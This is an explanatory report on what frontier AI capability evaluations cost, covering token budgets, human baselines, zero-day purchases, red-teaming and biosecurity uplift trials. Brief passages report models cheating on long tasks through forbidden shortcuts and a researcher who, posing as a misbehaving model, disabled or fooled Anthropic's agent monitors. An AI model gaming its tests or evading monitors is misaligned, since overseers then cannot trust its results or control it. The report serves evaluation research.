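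One possible explanation is that the exponent describes the fewest tokens with which any model succeeded, while the examples describe how many an evaluator would typically have to allow. The horizon results suggest this. Increasing the token budget 20-fold made horizons six or seven times longer, so the tokens needed to keep the *same* model 80% reliable rose with roughly the 1.5 to 1.7 power of task length. But The Last Ones fits the gentler curve better. If an hour's work needs 1 million tokens, a 20-hour attack would need 20 million with an exponent of 1.0 and about 270 million on the steeper curve. The observed minimum was 30 million.

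Evidence from elsewhere doesn't support a steeper curve either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the tokens GPT-5.4 generated per correct answer with the times of the fastest human solvers on a site of mathematical programming puzzles. Token use grew as human solving time raised to the power of 0.64. However, the study left out problems that the model failed more than half the time, and it counted only generated tokens, while AISI's budgets also include input tokens.

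The time a person needs for a single task is a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software tasks and found only a modest correlation between experts' difficulty ratings and the tokens agents used. Almost 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. So an evaluator can use the power law to budget for a whole suite but should expect its estimates for individual tasks to be badly wrong.

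### How fast token needs grow

If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year. The tokens needed for tasks at the limit of what models can do grow by that factor raised to the power *b*. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, horizons grow 5.9-fold a year, and the tokens needed grow between 3.5-fold (*b* = 0.7) and 5.9-fold (*b* = 1).

| Doubling time | Growth in task length per year | Growth in tokens, *b* = 0.7 | Growth in tokens, *b* = 1.0 |
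|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8× | 2.1× | 2.8× |
| 4.7 months | 5.9× | 3.5× | 5.9× |
| 3 months | 16× | 7× | 16× |

The bottom row is close to the slower of The Decoder's doubling times for recent models at 2.5 million tokens. If a 50-day doubling time lasted a whole year, which seems unlikely, token needs would grow by a factor of 35 to 160.

This arithmetic is flawed because it assumes newer models need as many tokens for a given task as older ones did. The 4.7-month trend contradicts that assumption, since AISI measured it at a constant 2.5 million tokens, and models were finishing increasingly long tasks without a larger budget. Mythos Preview completed the suite's six longest tasks, each at least eight hours of human work, on every attempt within that limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that in four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer output tokens on tasks they could solve,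 with one of the largest improvements in cyber.

They nonetheless attribute most of the progress between generations to models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Efficiency gains were smaller and less consistent. The range of 3.5 to 5.9 therefore best describes growth before any savings from efficiency. Using the steeper exponents from the horizon results would give 15 to 19. Nobody has published a figure that accounts for both the longer tasks and the savings, but budgets are already under pressure. By August, AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reported that some frontier evaluations needed hundreds of millions of tokens.

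### What the larger budgets cost

The dollar amounts are smaller than one might expect from the token counts. In the March study, with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

The table shows the most an evaluator could spend at the December 2026 list price of Claude Fable 5.2. The figures use an average price of about $2.15 per million tokens, based on 97% of tokens being input and 90% of that input being cached. The last column covers five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the number in AISI's capture-the-flag suite.

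| Limit per attempt (tokens) | Maximum per attempt | Maximum for 355 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $5 | $1,900 |
| 50 million | $108 | $38,000 |
| 100 million | $215 | $76,000 |
| 1 billion | $2,150 | $763,000 |

Actual bills should be well below these maximums because an attempt ends when the model succeeds. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, the 355 attempts would cost $3,550. Failures make a high limit expensive because a model that never finds the answer may continue until it runs out of tokens. On one of Irregular's challenges, successful attempts cost an average of $7.15, while the average across all attempts was $40.18. Evaluators can save some of the money spent on failures by stopping a model that keeps submitting the same wrong answer, as McFadyen and colleagues did.

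Some tests already have budgets of a billion tokens or more. In *MirrorCode*, a test that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, models must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a near-perfect copy of a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, while many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Models may have seen some of the original programs in training, so these results could overstate their abilities.

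For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI runs 30 tasks three times each and allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. If all 90 attempts cost as much as that $2,600 run, testing one model would cost $234,000. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best solve rate was 56% when the full benchmark came out in June, so there was still ample room to measure further progress.

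A test of whether a model could carry out weeks of AI research or a long intrusion would need a budget similar to MirrorCode's, though MirrorCode doesn't directly measure a dangerous capability.

### Two price trends in opposite directions

Whether using more tokens raises the total bill depends on token prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combの historical token prices with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering, with data from April 2024 to November 2025.

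They found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the price of running the frontier model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and did more reasoning. Both can be true because someone who wants last year's performance can buy it from a smaller, cheaper model, but an evaluator of frontier models has to test the new one.

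The estimates have some weaknesses for this purpose. The 5- to 10-fold fall applies to models that offered the best value at the time, and across all models the decline was almost half as fast. The software estimate uses only 21 price points. The other two benchmarks are question sets, which need far fewer tokens than a long cyberattack.

A rough calculation suggests that the cost of long agentic tasks is also rising. If tokens per task grow by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9 a year, the price per token would have to fall by 71% to 83% a year to keep the cost of a task constant. Anthropic's input price fell by only about 40% a year from Claude Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.2. At that rate, the cost of an attempt at the hardest tasks would still grow by a factor of about 2 to 3.5 a year, before any savings from efficiency.

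### Paying early for what soon gets cheap

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) argues from the same two trends that evaluators should accept the expense. A new capability first appears in a frontier model with a large compute budget, when few people can afford to use it, but within a year or so many people can. Evaluators who wait for the price to fall will therefore discover the capability at about the time it becomes widely available. Testing earlier costs more but gives people time to prepare. In May 2025 Cottier guessed that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

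If the price of the same performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the MirrorCode run that costs $2,600 now would cost $260 to $520 in a year and $26 to $104 in two. Cottier estimated a much wider range, a factor of 9 to 900 each year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

An obvious objection is that attackers have to pay for tokens too. If a model can break into a network only after spending a fortune, most criminals won't bother, and the evaluator has paid a lot to discover a danger that hardly anybody can exploit. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that can test this:

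**expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes**

On a challenge involving misused cryptography, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, so a success cost $224 on average. On a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in about 4% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either amount, so the low success rates offer little reassurance for tasks like these.

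It looks weak even for The Last Ones. At the Fable 5.2 rate above, 100 million tokens cost about $215. If attackers could match Mythos Preview's six successes in ten, they would pay at most about $360 per success for work that takes an expert 20 hours. But the simulated network is small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to it. Real defences would lower the success rate and raise the cost.

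Cost is a more serious barrier for the longest tasks. A task that takes $2,600 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten would cost $26,000 per success, which would put off most small criminal groups. But if prices fell at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, the same result would cost $2,600 to $5,200 a year later. Cost would then only delay these groups, so Cottier's case for testing early still holds. Irregular also warns that cost is the wrong measure for some attackers. A state attacking one well-defended target may have plenty of money but only one chance before it is detected, so it cares much more about how reliably the model succeeds.

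Evaluators can also use expected cost to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a model fails *n* independent attempts at a task, each costing *c* dollars. With 95% confidence, its success rate is below about 3/*n*, so its expected cost per success is above about *nc*/3, a third of what the evaluator has spent. To show that a success would cost attackers more than $1,000, an evaluator would need to spend about $3,000 on the task without a success. For a model that failed all 71 tasks in a suite, the total would be about $213,000. If the conclusion had to hold at next year's prices, the evaluator would need to spend five to ten times as much.

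All this assumes that attackers use the model no better than the evaluator did, but they might have a better scaffold. Irregular recommends allowing a margin for that. It also wants evaluators to state how much they spent on a task before giving up, because failure after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after $2.

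## What do test building, expert time and contractors cost?

Before a model can attempt a task, people have to write it, check it and usually time other people doing it. This skilled work is paid by the hour, so longer tasks cost more to prepare, and falling token prices don't reduce that cost.

### Building and checking a task

An agentic task needs instructions, an environment for the model to work in and a program that scores the result. The eight tasks in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measure how well a model chooses and interprets AI experiments, which bears on whether models could speed up the development of new models. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took 30 hours on average to design and implement. At $119 an hour, the rate they use for their human experts' time, this comes to about $3,570 per task, or $28,600 for all eight.

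People also have to check each task, because a scoring program accepts anything that meets its criteria, including a cheat. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed trial runs by agents, tried to break each task by hand and with AI, and had a person attempt it. METR also had someone complete every task in its suite at least once to confirm that it was possible. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of the paper that introduced time horizons, says METR left these attempts out of its human baselines because many were by its own staff or under different conditions.

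Experts checked *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of professional work such as consulting and corporate law, by redoing 96 tasks that they had neither written nor reviewed. They found a minor problem with the prompt, the scoring criteria or the accompanying data in 10% of the tasks. The tasks took 1.37 hours each on average, so the check needed about 130 hours of work, or less than $16,000 at $119 an hour.

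In biology, an evaluator may also have to check the scoring program against laboratory results. In one task from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a model writes code for a robot that joins pieces of DNA, and a simulator helps to check the code. The team ran code from OpenAI's o4-mini on a real robot three times, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly each time. The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulation, perhaps because a human assistant passed error messages back to it until the code ran.

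### Timing people

Hugging Face reports that the human baseline for METR's RE-Bench, the seven research engineering problems described earlier, consists of 71 expert attempts. Each attempt was capped at eight hours, so together they took at most 568 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. The attempts would cost up to $28,400 at that rate, and up to $67,600 at $119 an hour. Each expert also needed one to six H100 processors, which would add between $1,400 and $8,500 to the total at Hugging Face's rental price. Most of the cost of a human attempt is therefore labour, even on a test that uses this much computing.

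The time-horizon suite in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) took more human time, with over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, including those from RE-Bench. METR staff made 249 of the attempts, on tasks that take 30 seconds or less, so nearly all the hours went into the other 558. Those averaged about four and a half hours each, and only 286 of them succeeded. Since only successes count toward a software task's time, each usable result took almost nine hours of work on average.

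METR also paid bonuses to people who succeeded and to those who finished faster than others. It recorded their screens and audio so that staff could check for cheating, including the use of forbidden AI tools. Preventing AI use in human baselines is now hard. Liu and colleagues checked for it by using a freelancing site's screenshot feature and comparing submissions with answers written by models.

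| Human baseline | Total effort | Pay | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon suite, 2025 | 2,529 hours | at least $50 an hour (2026 rate) | at least $126,000, before bonuses |
| ABC-Bench, 2026 | 175 hours | $200 per finished task | about $7,000 |
| TasteVal, 2026 | 24 experts | $119 an hour | about $219,000, including computing |

The last column is calculated from the published effort and pay. The TasteVal total assumes that each expert made one run, at the reported average of $9,123.

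These projects spent money on different things. The biologists in ABC-Bench had doctorates or equivalent industry experience. They received a flat $200, or roughly $40 an hour, and had at most five hours per task. They scored only 20% to 33% on average, and every model tested beat the median biologist on all three tasks. The models may be better than experts, or a flat $200 may not get an expert's best work.

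Jaffe and Sherburn spent much more to avoid that doubt. They recruited people who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted as the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still beat that baseline. It reached the experts' scores with less than half the computing, at an average cost of $282 per run. At that price, a full evaluation of 48 runs would cost about $13,500, a sixteenth of what the human baseline cost.

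### What 100 tasks would cost

Suppose an evaluator wants a baseline for 100 tasks and pays three people to attempt each one. The table shows the cost in wages alone, at METR's minimum rate and at TasteVal's rate.

| Length of each task | Total hours | At $50 an hour | At $119 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 | $15,000 | $36,000 |
| 8 hours | 2,400 | $120,000 | $286,000 |
| 40 hours | 12,000 | $600,000 | $1,428,000 |

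The bottom row represents about six years of full-time work by one person. It covers three attempts per task, some of which may fail. If half of the attempts succeeded, as in METR's suite, and failures took as long as successes, getting three successes per task would cost about twice as much, or $1.2 million to $2.9 million for the 40-hour tasks.

Baselining a task starts to take more hours than building it at fairly modest task lengths. If a task takes 30 hours to build, three human attempts take longer than that once each attempt lasts more than ten hours. Longer tasks presumably take longer to build as well, but TasteVal suggests that building time grows more slowly than baselining time. Its average human run cost the equivalent of about 75 hours of paid time, while the task took 30 hours to build.

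The longest tasks probably cost more per hour than the table's lower rate. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and doubts that many experienced programmers would accept the work, since they might have to quit their jobs to do it. Contractors who accept $50 an hour for an evening's work may want much more for a task that takes a month.

### When tasks outgrow their baselines

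Most of METR's time-horizon tasks took contractors eight hours or less. By autumn 2025, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), frontier models could already complete many of them, so METR was building longer ones.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next set of measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of the title warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two groups of tasks added to the suite. Tasks in the first group are estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Those in the second are more open-ended, and some require judgement.

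Estimating how long a task would take is much cheaper than paying three people to do it. In the 2025 paper, METR did this for 21 of 169 tasks, which had no usable human time. It based some estimates on how long staff or testers took while checking a task. Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long tasks are more likely than short ones to have estimated times. Estimates are therefore more common at the long end of the scale, where the newest models score.

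Such estimates have been wrong on other tests. The experts who redid the *APEX-Agents* tasks took 1.37 hours on average, against an estimate of 1.70, so the estimates were about a quarter too high. Estimates by AI are less reliable. For *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on commercial work, practitioners reviewed an AI's estimates in several fields. They cut the total for software engineering from 2,458 hours to 946, but raised the total for healthcare from 86 hours to 132. A single multiplier can't correct these errors, because they go in both directions.

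How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times:

- The doubling time of the horizons moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- The margins of error on individual models' horizons widened by 14%.
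- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that many people fail is harder than the times of the successful ones suggest.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

With an error of that last kind, a model with a measured horizon of 12 hours could have a true horizon of 5 to 28 hours. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. An evaluator who only wants to know how fast models are improving can therefore save a lot of money by estimating. But estimates leave the level of ability very uncertain, and a developer whose policy sets a threshold at a particular level needs to know it. Even the trend is reliable only if the errors are similar across the suite. ErnestScribbler could not test whether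 METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time too.

Human time may also be an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the two on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the models rose steadily with human time, except among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. It is uncertain whether the steady relationship holds for tasks lasting weeks, for which measured times are scarcest.

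The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A fix that takes a maintainer one hour could count as anywhere from a 1-hour to an 18-hour task. METR's contractors know little about a project when they start, so its horizons describe what a new hire, rather than an experienced team member, could do.

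Open-ended tasks avoid some of these problems but add the cost of expert scoring. In one of METR's new tasks, models design evaluations and METR's researchers score them. Newsroom America reports that staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An evaluator pays for a human baseline once, but this scoring takes expert time for every model tested. If a model made 60 attempts and each took a researcher an hour to judge, scoring would add about $7,100 per model at $119 an hour.

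### The price of an unpublished flaw

For advanced cyber tests, the test material can cost more than the labour. A published software vulnerability is a weak test of whether a model can discover one, because the model's training data may describe it or the model may find it on the web. A harder test uses zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that someone had asked his company to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cyber benchmark using serious unpublished flaws. He said doing so responsibly would mean buying information on the exploit market, where one zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

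At those prices, the flaws for a 20-task test would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone built an environment or ran a model. Ten attempts at each task with a limit of 50 million tokens would cost at most about $22,000 at the Claude Fable 5.2 rate used earlier. Canal's figures come from one executive's quote in a news article, and less serious flaws may well be cheaper. But even at a tenth of the price, the flaws would cost several times as much as the computing.

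One frontier developer dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder" to discover new flaws. A genuine new exploit would show the capability without any purchase. But if the model found nothing, the evaluator wouldn't know whether the software contained a flaw that it should have found, so ruling out a capability requires targets with known flaws. The evaluator would also have to make sure that searching the open internet didn't harm anyone else's systems.

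A purchased flaw can also lose its value suddenly, because once the software's maker fixes it or another researcher publishes it, later models can learn about it. Keeping the flaw secret preserves the test but leaves the software's users exposed, which is an ethical problem for the evaluator.

### Red-teamers and transcript readers

Specialists who attack a system by hand are a recurring cost, since much of what they learn applies to only one model or one set of safeguards. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software the company uses to monitor its AI agents. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model might, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. At $119 an hour, the rate for TasteVal's machine learning researchers, one specialist costs $4,760 for a 40-hour week, and ten working for two weeks would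 cost about $95,000. Specialists in pathogens or in attacking industrial systems could cost more.

The same report describes eight open-ended challenges that METR used alongside its benchmarks, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. People have to read through the attempts to judge them, because no program can score them.

People also need to read the runs on automatically scored tasks, since METR found cheating in some apparently successful runs at long tasks. For the early version of the time-horizon paper, contractors read every run by every model in five groups of tasks to see why newer models did better. Jaffe and Sherburn now use an AI auditor to check each run for forbidden shortcuts, then confirm by hand whatever it flags.

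If a model makes 1,000 attempts and a person needs 20 minutes to read each transcript, reading all of them would take 333 hours and cost about $17,000 to $40,000 at the two rates used above. If software flagged one in ten and two people read each flagged transcript, the cost would fall to between $3,300 and $7,900. The saving depends on the software detecting the cheating, and 20 minutes is probably far too short for an attempt that ran for days.

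### Saturation as depreciation

An evaluator can spread a test's fixed cost over the models it tests, as a company spreads the cost of a machine over the years it expects to use it. Once models saturate a test by scoring close to the maximum, the test has little value left for measuring the frontier, even if it still works perfectly.

METR's suite was cheap by this standard for most of the time it was in use. Its public log lists a little over 20 models added between March 2025 and May 2026, when METR warned about the suite's reliability. The $126,000 cost of human baselines comes to about $6,000 per model, not counting the tasks METR added in January 2026. A suite of 100 tasks lasting 40 hours each would cost much more. If it were used to test only eight models before going out of date, the baselines alone would cost $75,000 to $179,000 per model.

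METR's suite was visibly declining before the warning. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, a figure later corrected to about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the upper limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

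Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but the trend in time horizons makes it an expensive one. If the best model has a horizon of *h* hours, horizons double every *d* months and the suite is informative up to tasks of *L* hours, then:

**useful life in months = *d* × log₂(*L* / *h*)**

Doubling the length of the tasks therefore keeps the suite useful for only one more doubling time, but it doubles the cost of timing people on them. The table starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and assumes that the evaluator adds 20 tasks of the stated length and pays three people to attempt each. The two doubling times are four months, from Newsroom America, and seven months, from the original paper.

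| Length of added tasks | Life if horizons double every 4 months | Life if they double every 7 months | Baseline cost at $50 to $119 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 7 months | 12 months | $120,000 to $286,000 |
| 80 hours | 11 months | 19 months | $240,000 to $571,000 |
| 160 hours | 15 months | 26 months | $480,000 to $1.14 million |

Lee's estimate that tasks of up to 160 hours would extend the benchmark's life by at least a couple of years fits the slower trend. A suite extended to 40 hours in February 2026 would have gone out of date in September on the faster trend. Even these figures overstate how long a suite lasts. METR's measurements became unreliable at 16 hours, although its hardest tasks take people about 30 hours. A suite therefore seems to stop working well when the horizon reaches roughly half the length of its longest tasks, which would shorten every entry by another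 four to seven months.

Major developers had used tasks from ABC-Bench, a biosecurity benchmark, in their assessments since 2025. By the time Liu and colleagues published the full results in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score at designing DNA fragments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores at programming a robot. Those two tasks can no longer show whether a later model is better. Scores could still improve on the third task, which involves getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. But both of those Claude models and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at it, so evaluators can't use it to measure those models without access to versions that refuse less. The human baselines cost only about $7,000, so the financial loss was small, but a replacement that still challenges the models will probably need longer tasks or stronger experts.

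The way a test is scored can keep it useful for longer. TasteVal awards points on a continuous scale, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best possible result is far better than their experts achieved, so a model that beats the experts can still improve its score. They compare the newest models with a reference model, Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into human terms. Runs by the reference model cost hundreds of dollars instead of thousands, but the conversion still relies on the original experts.

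Keeping tasks secret also helps, because a model trained on a task's solution may pass without having the skill. Jaffe and Sherburn don't publish their tasks, and when METR tests open-source models on its private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that don't retain data. But another evaluator can't reuse a secret test and may have to pay to build and baseline its own.

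## What do trials with human participants cost?

A model's test scores measure what it can do alone, but biological risk mostly involves a person using the model. That person has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and do physical work. An uplift trial measures how much the model helps such a person. The largest public laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and developers had released newer models before its results came out.

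### Why high scores don't settle the question

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a METR (2026) essay by a researcher who helped run the trial. But specialists write such questions in technical language, and an expert can discard a bad suggestion and use the rest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the paper reporting the trial, suggests that a novice may not know what to ask or may be unable to tell when an answer is wrong.

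Epoch AI concluded that developers' biology tests largely failed to address the most sceptical position because they didn't measure physical bottlenecks. It also concluded that settling the matter would probably require physical uplift studies.

Two trials reached very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers at Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. In the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which ran in the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site found no significant benefit from models.

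### How a trial works

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. If participants chose for themselves whether to use a model, those who did might also be more capable or more motivated, and the evaluator would mistake that difference for the model's effect.

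The control group had ordinary internet access. Anthropic argues that the internet is the easiest alternative for people to reach, so a model adds risk only to the extent that it improves on a search engine. Keeping AI out of a control group takes work now that search engines include it. Active Site supplied laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and put the groups in separate rooms. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional AI use. The other group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

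The tasks were proxies for the skills needed to make a virus. Active Site used non-pathogenic materials and kept the tasks separate, so finishing all of them did not produce anything dangerous. Participants got a goal, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no other instructions. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Graders did not know which group a sample came from. Two couriers, who had no other part in the assessment, collected the samples and mixed them before testing. This prevents graders from favouring the group they expect to do better, but adds staff. The trial also needed an ethics board, a biosafety committee, outside advisers and a panel to decide who had attended enough sessions to count.

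### What $1.9 million paid for

METR puts the total cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions. Together they spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, which puts the total cost at $84 per laboratory hour.

Hong and colleagues don't give the hourly pay, so any breakdown is an estimate. At $20 to $30 an hour, participants would have received $450,000 to $680,000. METR says the trial took four people more than a year. If each cost $120,000 to $180,000, the team cost another $480,000 to $720,000. That leaves roughly $500,000 to $970,000 for laboratory space, equipment, materials, bonuses and ethics review, or $22 to $43 for each hour a participant spent in the laboratory. The true cost may be higher, since Hong and colleagues thank several companies for contributions to operations, including space and equipment,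 and don't say who paid for them.

METR considers the money a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who can organise such a trial. It compares the $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for building the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions. An evaluator can run a question set again on each new model, whereas a trial needs new participants. But METR argues that models beat most question sets within months, which makes the annual costs closer than they look.

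### Why size drives cost

Success in a trial is partly luck, so the evaluator needs enough people to tell a real effect from chance. If *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it, the approximate number needed is:

**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 5% to 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 137 people per group.

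The table also includes a rough cost for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, assuming that half of the $1.9 million was a fixed cost and the rest was about $6,200 per participant.

| Success without and with the model | People per group | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 46 | $1.5 million |
| 5% and 15% | 137 | $2.6 million |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 317 | $4.9 million |
| 5% and 10% | 431 | $6.3 million |
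| 1% and 3% | 764 | $10.4 million |

METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the larger trials might be cheaper than this. But the formula slightly underestimates the number of participants needed when successes are rare. The exact test that Active Site used would need about 20 more people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 15%.

Halving the difference to be detected from ten percentage points to five roughly triples the number of people needed. A trial also needs more people when success is rarer, even if the model multiplies the success rate by the same factor. Detecting a tripling takes 137 people per group when the starting rate is 5%, and 764 when it is 1%. This is a problem for biosecurity, because novices almost never finish the hardest tasks, which would reveal the most about danger.

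Active Site ran into this problem. From pilot work, it expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the main sequence, and calculated that it needed about 75 people in each. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. Only five of the 76 people with just the internet (6.6%) and four of the 77 with models (5.2%) succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that with a base rate that low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, though it does count against the large effect that many people expected.

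Measuring partial progress gets more information from the same participants. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. It also grew cells successfully more often, 68.8% against 55.3%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing that completions were rare, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Participants who got further before failing still didn't complete the task, but some might have with more than eight weeks.

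### Trials on paper

Most uplift trials skip the laboratory and ask people to write a plan or protocol, which takes days instead of weeks.

The early trials are now mainly of historical interest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial by the research organisation RAND in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a model and some with only the internet. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, but the models dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI also found no significant effect in a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students.

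Controlled trials were still uncommon among developers in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies and listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. Anthropic ran the trial for Claude Opus 4, hiring participants through two contracting firms and using the consultancy Deloitte to grade their plans.

Anthropic has since run larger trials with biologists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes the company's system card, includes the results for Anthropic's newest model. The developer Reflection reports its own trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a pilot study with hands-on work.

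| Trial | Participants | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Up to 2 days | Compared plans with an internet-only group's |
| Los Alamos, OpenAI's o1, 2025 | About 10 | One laboratory procedure | Too small for a significant result |
| Active Site, mid-2025 models | 153 novices | 39 sessions over 8 weeks | No significant difference in completion |
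| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 57 novices | From one task to two months of tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 28 biologists with doctorates | 16 hours each | Better protocols, none complete |
| Reflection, Beam, November 2026 | 20 novices | One planning task | Neither model gave material help |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | 16 in each of two scenarios | 16 hours each | Graders estimated 15 working days to do the same without it |

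Of these trials, only Active Site's has a known budget. The cost of the others has to be estimated from participant-hours. The estimate below, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial, uses the $40 and $119 an hour that other evaluators paid experts. Its figures for grading hours, staff time and fees are guesses.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, 448 hours | $18,000 | $53,000 |
| Grading 33 protocols, 2 to 6 hours each | $3,000 | $24,000 |
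| Two staff for 4 to 10 weeks, at $119 an hour | $38,000 | $95,000 |
| Recruitment fees, ethics review, secure computers | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $69,000 | $212,000 |

Even the high total is about a ninth of what Active Site spent, mostly because each person worked for 16 hours instead of about 150 and nobody needed a laboratory. The model wrote five of the 33 protocols as an agent, without a human participant.

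### What a small trial can detect

Trials on paper can use smaller groups partly because graders award points instead of recording success or failure. If scores differ between people with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the evaluator wants to detect an average difference of *δ*, the formula becomes:

**people per group = 15.7 × (*σ* / *δ*)²**

With ten people per group, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is about 1.25 standard deviations, which is a big effect. If a model moved the average person by half a standard deviation, a trial would need about 63 people per group to detect it reliably.

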